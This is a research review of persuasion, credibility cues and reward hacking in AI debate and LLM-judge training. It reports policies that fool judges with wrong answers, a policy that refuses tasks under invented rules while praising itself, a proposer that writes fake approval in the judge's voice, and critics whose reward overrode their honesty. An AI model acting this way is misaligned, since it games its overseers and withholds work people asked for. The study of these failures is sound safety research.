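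In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had an AI judge choose between a correct answer and a confidently argued wrong one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and another argued forcefully and emotionally for the wrong one. The judge read both in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence. Neither side could reply to the other, despite the word "debates" in the title. The same model played all three roles, and they repeated the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and word limits from 30 to 300.

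Agarwal and Khanna measured a confidence-weighted override rate, which is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all verdicts. A judge that gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, but is half as confident in those verdicts as in the rest, has a rate of 11% instead of 20%. For most of the models, the rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90–120 words. They suggest that shorter answers omit details the judge needs, while longer ones leave more room for rhetoric.

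That is plausible, and it matters for choosing word limits in debates, but the experiment can't confirm it because both sides always had the same limit. A more basic weakness is that the correct answer was always neutral and the wrong one always emotional, with no comparison in which both were neutral. Some of the judge's errors may have come from lack of knowledge rather than from the rhetoric. The experiment shows that small models sometimes endorse confident falsehoods, but not how much the confidence contributed.

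### Invented references

Early findings about citations conflicted. CALM treats trust in citations as a known bias, and Ye and colleagues tested it with book references that a model had invented, including page numbers. But when *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added genuine references to answers, GPT-4o-mini did not raise its scores. It often called the references unnecessary and gave that as a reason for a lower score.

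The 2026 results suggest that a citation can count against an answer as well as for it. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse of two answers, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but when they added one to the better answer, it fell to 41%. The ordinary judges of 2026 were also biased when the citation was on the better answer. A benchmark with citations only on worse answers would have recorded the first result as an improvement, although the judge was reacting to the citation and not the quality of the answers.

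It is unclear whether this distrust is a mistake. Some of the invented citations were implausible, and a judge that spots a made-up book has good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle the question.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. The models were responding to claims, not grading rival answers, but the comparison is still useful. Both kinds of citation raised error rates above those for claims with no citation. Fabricated citations attached to true claims had the largest effect, raising the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. An error about a true claim would normally mean doubting it, so this looks more like distrust of the citation than deference to it.

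The journal's prestige made almost no difference, whereas an expert source had swayed the less involved students in Missouri. But status can still sway models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers by source and found that judges preferred an expert's answer to an ordinary person's, a person's to a model's, and a model's to one of unknown origin. It also labelled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. On one set of questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards whichever answer was labelled 2025.

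In debate, this means the weight b in the illustrative formula can be negative for some cues. Training against a judge that penalises dubious-looking citations should teach debaters to stop inventing citations, but the judge might also penalise an honest debater for citing a real source that is obscure.

### Length, formatting and polish

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises early work, from 2023, on reward models, which score answers for use in training. These models gave longer answers higher scores even when the additional text didn't help. In 2024 other researchers introduced a win rate that statistically removes the effect of length. In a separate analysis that year, researchers argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The same overlap between length and information made Chaiken's first experiment hard to interpret.

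Newer models often prefer shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a model rewrote correct solutions to school maths problems at two or three times the length, keeping the same answer. An older reward model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 83.7% when it was long. Four newer reward models all did worse with the long version. One model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

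*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that AI judges from the same period can differ in whether they favor longer answers. Soumik showed five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even the judges that favored padding could tell complete answers from incomplete ones, since all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one was a cut-off copy.

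Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with Markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Formatted text may be easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that readability explains only part of the preference.

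The effect of fluent prose is harder to isolate, because clear writing is often part of what a judge should reward. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, for example, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But both answers were factually correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite could easily make it less so, which means some of the changed verdicts may have been justified.

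Lukassen and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers on Jev, one of the decision models. Jev was no more likely to choose the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer was written more elaborately. This suggests that elaborate writing and length are separate cues, and that a word limit would not deal with both.

### How judges changed between 2024 and 2026

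Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two ordinary judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), five from 2026 and eight decision models. The table compares them cue by cue.

| Cue | Ordinary judges, 2024 to 2026 | Decision models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Nearly gone: an excess of 37 and 21 in 100 for the 2024 judges, at most 6 for those of 2026 | All eight biased, by up to 24 in 100 |
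| Padding | Reversed: GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards it, the 2026 judges penalise it | Three biased when the better answer is padded |
| Emotional tone | No weaker | All eight biased, more strongly than for any other cue |
| Invented citations | No weaker | Tend to penalise the answer with the citation |
| Claim that most people prefer an answer | No 2026 judge biased | Five biased |
| Name of a well-known model | No 2026 judge biased | Three biased |

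Order bias, the best-known bias, has almost disappeared from ordinary judges, but others have persisted or changed direction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers twelve biases, reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them. A debater that learned to pad its answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo would do worse with a 2026 judge, so developers can't assume that last year's list of cues still applies.

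In most of the tests, adding a cue mainly changed verdicts that the decision models were unsure of. It changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which changed even confident verdicts. The results of the other tests fit the predictions that cues have more influence on judges who can't follow the arguments or who face ambiguous ones.

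Cues can also affect a judge without changing the verdict. For several cues, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. If developers use that probability as a training reward, a model can learn from a cue that never appears to change a decision.

### What models learn from an AI judge

In the experiments so far, researchers chose and added the cues. A model in training, called the policy, has to learn what the judge rewards. Four studies from 2026 examine this with a judge and no critic, a setup Google DeepMind also uses as a baseline in its debate experiments.

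Zhou had Qwen3 models train on their own verdicts. A model wrote several answers to each school maths problem, judged them without an answer key, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou then checked the final answers against the key. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% of the answers were correct, much the same as before.

A short calculation shows how large such a gap can get. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

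pass rate − accuracy = (1 − c) × f − c × m

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − c. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the policy from writing out its reasoning, which left room for a gap of up to about 80 points. When the policy could reason, it solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap is therefore close to a worst case, but a model working near the limit of its ability would also get many problems wrong, which would leave room for a large gap.

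The policy doesn't seem to have learned the cues discussed so far. Its accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, and they were neatly structured solutions with bad arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them, and even when Zhou required three judges from different families to agree, they passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same inflation, but the answers in those runs became longer, so length alone can't explain what the judges were accepting.

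Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one its judge rated highest. Choosing the best of 16 instead of taking a single program raised the real pass rate on the tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's approval and that pass rate from 20 points to 59.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied whether the damage from judge hacking depends on how good the judge is or on how far it is ahead of the policy it trains. Wang trained two small policies on school maths problems with eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. With the worst judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a better judge, acceptance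 rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

For example, one accepted answer is to a problem that asks how many pictures three people drew in total. The answer correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. It has no citation or appeal to authority, only a tidy layout and a confident tone.

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the judge caused its lack of progress when the judge provided the reward. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with the key, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence of a problem with the judge.

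Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were fooled less badly (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings). The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was weaker (−0.30) and could be zero. In a comparison Wang specified in advance, one policy fooled a judge with a larger lead 3.5 times sooner than another policy fooled a judge with a smaller lead. These results suggest that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about debate, which usually relies on a judge weaker than the debaters.

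### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model in training can only exploit the ones it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict which comes first:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the policy produces it in only 1% of its attempts. The judge accepts a second kind 60% of the time, and the policy produces it in 4% of its attempts. Per 1,000 attempts, the first kind earns 9 rewards and the second earns 24, so training should reinforce the second kind sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the first.

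Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real work, such as a bare assertion of correctness, in 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a weakness in 12 of those runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, a measure that combines the judge's error rate with the policy's habits. The error rate alone identified the right pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2.

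The original policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. Without that step, the policy exploited nothing within 300 training steps. By contrast, language models already produce citations, fluent prose and long answers constantly. If the exposure account also applies to these cues, the policy should quickly learn to use them whenever the judge rewards them, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

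Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An accepted exploit scores only a little above average on an easy problem, where most attempts earn a reward, but on a hard problem it may be the only attempt that does. In these runs, it received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems. This is worrying for scalable oversight, which mainly concerns hard problems.

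Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. This supports the prediction that removing one cue leaves the others, although these patterns are much cruder than citations or a confident tone.

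### Does it help if the judge thinks harder?

The persuasion experiments suggested that making a capable judge examine each claim should increase the influence of good arguments. However, Hwang and colleagues found that asking an AI judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict tended to increase the effect of persuasive language, because the judge repeated that language in its own justification. Explicitly telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some kinds of persuasive language but left the effect of others largely unchanged.

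In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out reasoning before scoring with judges that score immediately, using both as sources of reward. They trained small models as judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the gold standard. The reasoning judges also learned from examples of the larger model's reasoning. On a fixed test, the two types agreed with the gold standard almost equally well, but they had very different effects in training.

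Policies trained against judges that scored immediately earned nearly the maximum reward, but the gold standard's ratings of them eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size, though it happened later with larger ones. For policies trained against the reasoning judges, the gold standard's ratings rose as well, slowly at first and then steeply after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

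Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of the policies that had seemed most successful. It was consistently refusing to do the task, inventing a rule to justify the refusal and adding a favourable assessment of its own response. The gold-standard judge still rewarded this behaviour after the researchers changed its instructions to target it. The behaviour also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where this small model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several leading models.

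In Liu and colleagues' study, the policy learned during training to fabricate credibility cues. The reasoning judges protected against simpler exploits, but the policy found one that fooled stronger judges too. The researchers noticed this only because they read the outputs. Without an answer key, a high rating from a stronger judge does not prove that an output is good.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still visible, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

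This is good evidence that what the judge does with its extra effort matters more than the amount. But Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the maths problems on its own. On the coding problems, the smallest judge got most of its own solutions wrong, and committing to an answer first widened the gap between its approval rate and the real pass rate from 59 to 64 points. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't reliably answer alone, so many of its judges will be in the same position as the smallest judge.

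## People judging detective-story debates with planted rhetoric

The classic persuasion experiments had no right answer, and most of the experiments on AI graders had no opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used both, with people as judges. They had 400 people each read one debate between two AI models about who committed the crime in a detective story, and they planted manipulative rhetoric on one side of most of the debates. After dropping two people who failed a simple question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast, they analysed 369 verdicts. (The lead author is Gefei Liu of Brown University, not the Liu who led the study of reasoning judges.)

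### Four mysteries, 68 debates

The stories come from True Detective, a benchmark of short mysteries with known solutions. One debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses an innocent rival, whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious after the culprit. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the rival is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

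Each side spoke three times, first to retell the facts that favoured it, then to accuse its suspect, and finally to rebut the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence but were told not to invent any. The judges never saw the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them. They earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, making two versions for each style and side. This gave 17 debates per story, or 68 in total. The table describes the styles and shows how far each one shifted verdicts, in percentage points, towards the side that used it.

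| Style | What the rewritten side did | Shift | 95% interval | Judges who later identified the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one early point the standard for judging everything else, and kept returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 8% |
| Overlooked fallacies | Used one of seven common fallacies, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 8% |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 8% |
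| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 21% |

Only jargon is a pure credibility cue. The verbose side gave a second relevant reason with its own supporting facts, so a judge who preferred it may have been responding to argument quality. "Anchoring" is also used more loosely here than in psychology. In the detective debates, it means that a debater keeps returning to a relevant point. In psychology, it usually means that an irrelevant number pulls people's judgments toward it. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), for example, legal professionals gave sentences closer to a number they knew was random, even when they had thrown the dice themselves.

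### Separating rhetoric from truth

Each style went to the debater accusing the culprit in half of the rewritten debates and to the debater accusing the rival in the other half. Agarwal and Khanna, by contrast, had used forceful language only for wrong answers. In this design, if rhetoric persuades people on its own, it should help whichever side uses it.

To measure that pull, Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

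log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

Here p is the probability that a judge chooses side A, which always spoke first. X is +1 if side A used the rhetoric, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. The constant α measures any general preference for side A, and β measures the effect of the rhetoric. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which give side A a 69.3% chance of winning when it uses the rhetoric and 52.0% when side B does. The main result is half of that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the rhetoric (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

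Liu and colleagues registered this as their main test in advance, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found afterwards. The effects of the individual styles are much less certain. Only about 75 people judged each style, and none of the four effects is significant alone. There is also no sign that the effects differ from one another (p = .956), so the order in the table shouldn't be read as a ranking.

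The regression also assumes that rhetoric helps both speakers equally, in log-odds, but the raw figures don't fit this well. Side A won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when it used the rhetoric and 49.7% when side B used it. Compared with the plain debates, rhetoric helped the second speaker a lot but didn't help the first. The 8.6-point gain from using rhetoric may therefore not apply equally to both speakers. This difference could be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates and a test of the mismatch is at the edge of significance (p ≈ .05).

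The shift matters for training mainly if it makes wrong answers win. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit used the rhetoric, and about 43% of the time when the debater accusing the wrong suspect used it. In the second case the wrong answer won more often than the right one, so a debater free to choose its side would start to learn to choose the wrong one.

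However, judges were right in only 51% of the plain debates, so truth had almost no advantage even before the rhetoric was added. By comparison, human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were right in 88% of debates. In the illustrative formula from earlier, a push of 0.37 would lower an honest side's chance of winning from 73% to 65%. The detective debates therefore show how rhetoric can affect judges when the arguments are nearly balanced, which fits the prediction that cues matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. With only four stories, it is hard to say how the effect would vary across other questions.

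### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Both gaps were larger than the effect of the rhetoric.

This could happen because the first speaker introduced the case to judges who hadn't read the story. *From Bench to Jury Box* describes research on jurors in which early decisions affect how people see later evidence. A judge who suspects the colonel early on may take everything afterwards as evidence for or against the colonel.

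But Liu and colleagues never swapped the speaking order within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. The accuracy figures in the next table cover the participants who explained their verdicts in writing. The website column shows the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes that readers of the full story cast against the two suspects.

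| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Participants who were right | Culprit's share of website votes | AI models right in the plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

The website's readers didn't struggle with the last two stories, which is some evidence that the order had a real effect and that these stories weren't simply harder. However, a story can be easy to solve when read in full and still produce a lopsided debate. A cleaner test would run each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

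The AI models that Liu and colleagues used to screen the debates instead favored the second speaker, choosing that speaker 15 times out of 24 across the four plain debates. That is a small sample, but other experiments with AI judges have also found an advantage for the last speaker. A correction for speaking order that works for AI judges could therefore worsen the bias in human judges.

### Does noticing the rhetoric help?

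After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about biased argument. In the rewritten debates, 30% correctly named the side that had used the rhetoric, and 11% identified the style. Participants who correctly named the side had chosen it in their verdicts less often than the others had (48% against 63%, p = .014).

Participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be readier to call that debater biased. Their answers are therefore not good evidence that people who spot manipulation resist it. Participants were also poor at telling whether a debate contained planted rhetoric. Of those who judged a plain debate, 49% reported biased arguing, compared with 55% of those who judged a rewritten one.

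Noticing the rhetoric also did not make people more accurate. Those who correctly identified which side used it chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. This is unsurprising because half of the rhetoric supported the true answer, so a judge who marks down every manipulative debater will reject some honest ones along with the liars. Such a judge might still be useful in training, since debaters would have less reason to use rhetoric.

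People who said they knew the relevant bias well followed the rhetoric as often as people who didn't, and experience judging debates did not reliably improve accuracy. The most confident participants were right less than half the time.

### Judges who cited physical evidence

Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but note that the association doesn't show that it would.

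The breakdown by story gives more reason for caution, because almost all the mentions of physical evidence came from two stories. In the quarterback story, people who cited it were right slightly less often than people who didn't (63% against 76%). The whole advantage comes from the necklace story, where people who cited it were right 85% of the time and those who didn't were right 25% of the time.

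In that story, the main physical clue was the heel marks, which pointed to Fiona. Someone who had decided she was guilty would naturally mention them, whatever had led to the decision. People who suspected the colonel tended to mention his pockets, which the researchers often classed as an argument about opportunity. So whether a judge was counted as citing physical evidence depended partly on which suspect they chose. Citing it didn't reliably protect participants from the rhetoric either, since those who did so sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

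### Rhetoric that no opponent could answer

Liu and colleagues had six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge each rewritten debate. They kept a debate only if the rhetoric moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Otherwise they generated it again. In one version of the trophy story, jargon cut the number of models that chose the right side from five to none.

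The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric may well have a smaller effect. But training against an AI judge also selects for rhetoric that works on the judge, and does so more intensively. If the result holds, rhetoric that develops in such training could also sway the people who check the verdicts. An unscreened set of debates would have shown how much the selection affected the estimate.

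The more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the planted rhetoric. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side, they left the other side's words unchanged. Even in the plain debates, each model replied to a fixed summary of its opponent's position rather than the actual wording. So if one debater offered a false choice between two explanations, the other could not point out a third. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, told their debaters to point out flaws in each other's reasoning.

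In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the opponent had a rebuttal but no chance to rebut the rhetoric. The experiment therefore tested only whether judges see through rhetoric unaided, and often they didn't. It did not test whether a debater can expose a trick or whether a judge recognises the exposure, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that rhetoric can sway judges even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond. Irving and Askell hoped for judges who would correct a bias once someone pointed it out, but nobody pointed it out to these judges.

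The experiment can't test the argument that cues cancel when both sides use them, because only one side ever used the rhetoric. It also had no consultancy condition, where people hear from a single advocate, so it can't show whether people are easier to mislead in a debate than in consultancy.

### Checklists for human judges

Liu and colleagues propose that a debate judge work through a checklist before giving a verdict, covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They borrow the idea from the courts, citing *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), which argues that trial judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating. The checklist is meant to prompt that deliberation.

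Liu and colleagues write that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. But when Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists, they don't report any test of them in court. Their evidence comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system cut the rate of unsafe diagnostic work from 45.2% to 32.7%. The benefit may not transfer to debate judges, because a reminder helps a doctor who has forgotten a possible illness, while a debate judge already has both arguments in view and has trouble weighing them. Guthrie and colleagues also warn that judges sometimes get round a list of factors by relying on just a few.

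In a more direct test with 80 Swedish law students, some rated each piece of evidence before rating the case as a whole, and the others rated only the whole. Rating the pieces first made the total evidence seem weaker but did not change the students' decisions about guilt.

Warning judges about bias is unlikely to be enough. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making*, notes that courses on bias often leave judges aware of their shortcomings but without guidance on how to address them. The review finds better support for asking people to explain why the opposite conclusion might be true, which has reduced anchoring and overconfidence. A debate already supplies the opposite case, but reading the opposing argument may take less thought than constructing one. Researchers could easily test this by asking judges to write the best case for the side they are about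 to reject.

Practice with feedback is another option. Guthrie and colleagues note that trial judges seldom learn whether they were right, which makes it hard for their intuitions to improve. Researchers can give debate judges that feedback by using questions with known answers. Participants in the detective study had one practice debate before the one that counted.

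## Long critiques in Google DeepMind's debate training

In the detective debates, researchers added the rhetoric themselves, and the other side could not answer it. In training, debaters can discover what persuades a judge. In 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to debate competition mathematics, where they could check every answer. Debate reduced judge hacking, but only after they limited how much the critic could write.

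### How the training works

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both debaters. As proposer, it reads a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. It reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. As critic, it reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private again and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model named Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge's weights don't change during training.

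The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the verdicts makes the reward less noisy.

In debate training, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for measurement, because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, which has no critic. They also trained one model directly on the correct answers to estimate the upper limit on performance.

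The judge was not much weaker than the debaters. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

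### A measure that catches hacking in both directions

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues look for a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts track the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A score of 1 means the verdicts match the answer key perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

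The table applies the formula to invented figures for a proposer that gets 70 answers out of 100 right at every stage.

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| The proposer has learned to persuade | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| The critic has learned to persuade | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

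The proposer's reward rises in one case and falls in the other, but the MCC falls in both. The judge is frozen, so the cause must be a change in what the debaters write.

That change could come from the proposer improving rather than from persuasion. A better proposer may stop making obvious mistakes, and the subtle ones that remain are harder for any judge to catch. A falling MCC is therefore better evidence of hacking when the proposer's reward rises while its accuracy falls.

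### What the proposer learned without a critic

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer had learned to include approval of its answer in the answer itself, written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

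Meanwhile, the judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights hadn't changed, so the proposer's answers must have caused the drop. In the persuasion models' terms, the proposer had learned to reduce the judge's elaboration. Length is only a rough sign of how much checking a judge does, but Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge's evaluations became more superficial and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

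One of the published examples is a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of the pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. After its solution, the proposer added long passages of approval in the voices of the critic and the judge. The real judge restated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

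Tricks like this work on any problem, so they carry over easily to new ones. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model that trained on correct answers now did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. For the baseline, the gap between practised and new problems widened only a little. Skill at convincing the judge evidently carries over more easily than skill at mathematics.

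### What changed with a critic

With a critic present, the judge went back to working through solutions step by step. Its MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of declining. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

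(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a large share of a small gap, and it is quite uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would recover 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

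They consider the stability more important than the higher peak, and that seems right. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when the baseline's accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop its training then.

To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The proposer therefore changed more slowly than in the baseline, which could account for part of the delay in hacking. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help separate the two explanations.

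Some of the critiques helped the judge confirm a flaw in an answer to a problem it couldn't solve itself, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018. In one debate, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no suitable set of positive numbers gives that value. The judge made a very long attempt at the problem and never reached the correct minimum, but it confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

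Critics also learned less useful critiques. They pointed out skipped steps, which was often fair, and quibbled over a problem's wording, such as whether its numbers were real or complex. Quibbles rarely won a majority of votes, but they sometimes won one or two, which still earned some reward because the votes were averaged.

Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, as their default instructions required. By the end, the reward had overridden this instruction to be honest, and critics rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling critics to make the strongest case against every solution, and those critics ended up behaving the same way.

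### Critics that won by length

All of these results depend on a word limit. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that in the early runs without one, longer critiques came to win almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The DeepMind researchers don't explain the collapse in detail, but a critic that always wins leaves the proposer with little to learn from. If right and wrong answers both get none of the eight votes, the proposer gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, by contrast, critics often fooled the judge but proposers still improved.

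Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's bias towards long texts. Soumik's padding test provides some independent support, since a Gemini Flash model favoured the longer answers, with a score of +0.24. But that test used Flash rather than Flash Lite, and padded answers rather than critiques. A longer critique may also raise more objections, and a judge that can't dismiss them all has some reason to doubt the solution. The early runs can't separate these explanations because they didn't compare padded critiques with equally long ones that had more substance.

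The finding may not apply to newer judges either. Lukassen and colleagues found that ordinary judges from 2026 penalise padding, so a critic trained against one of them might gain nothing from length and instead exploit some other weakness.

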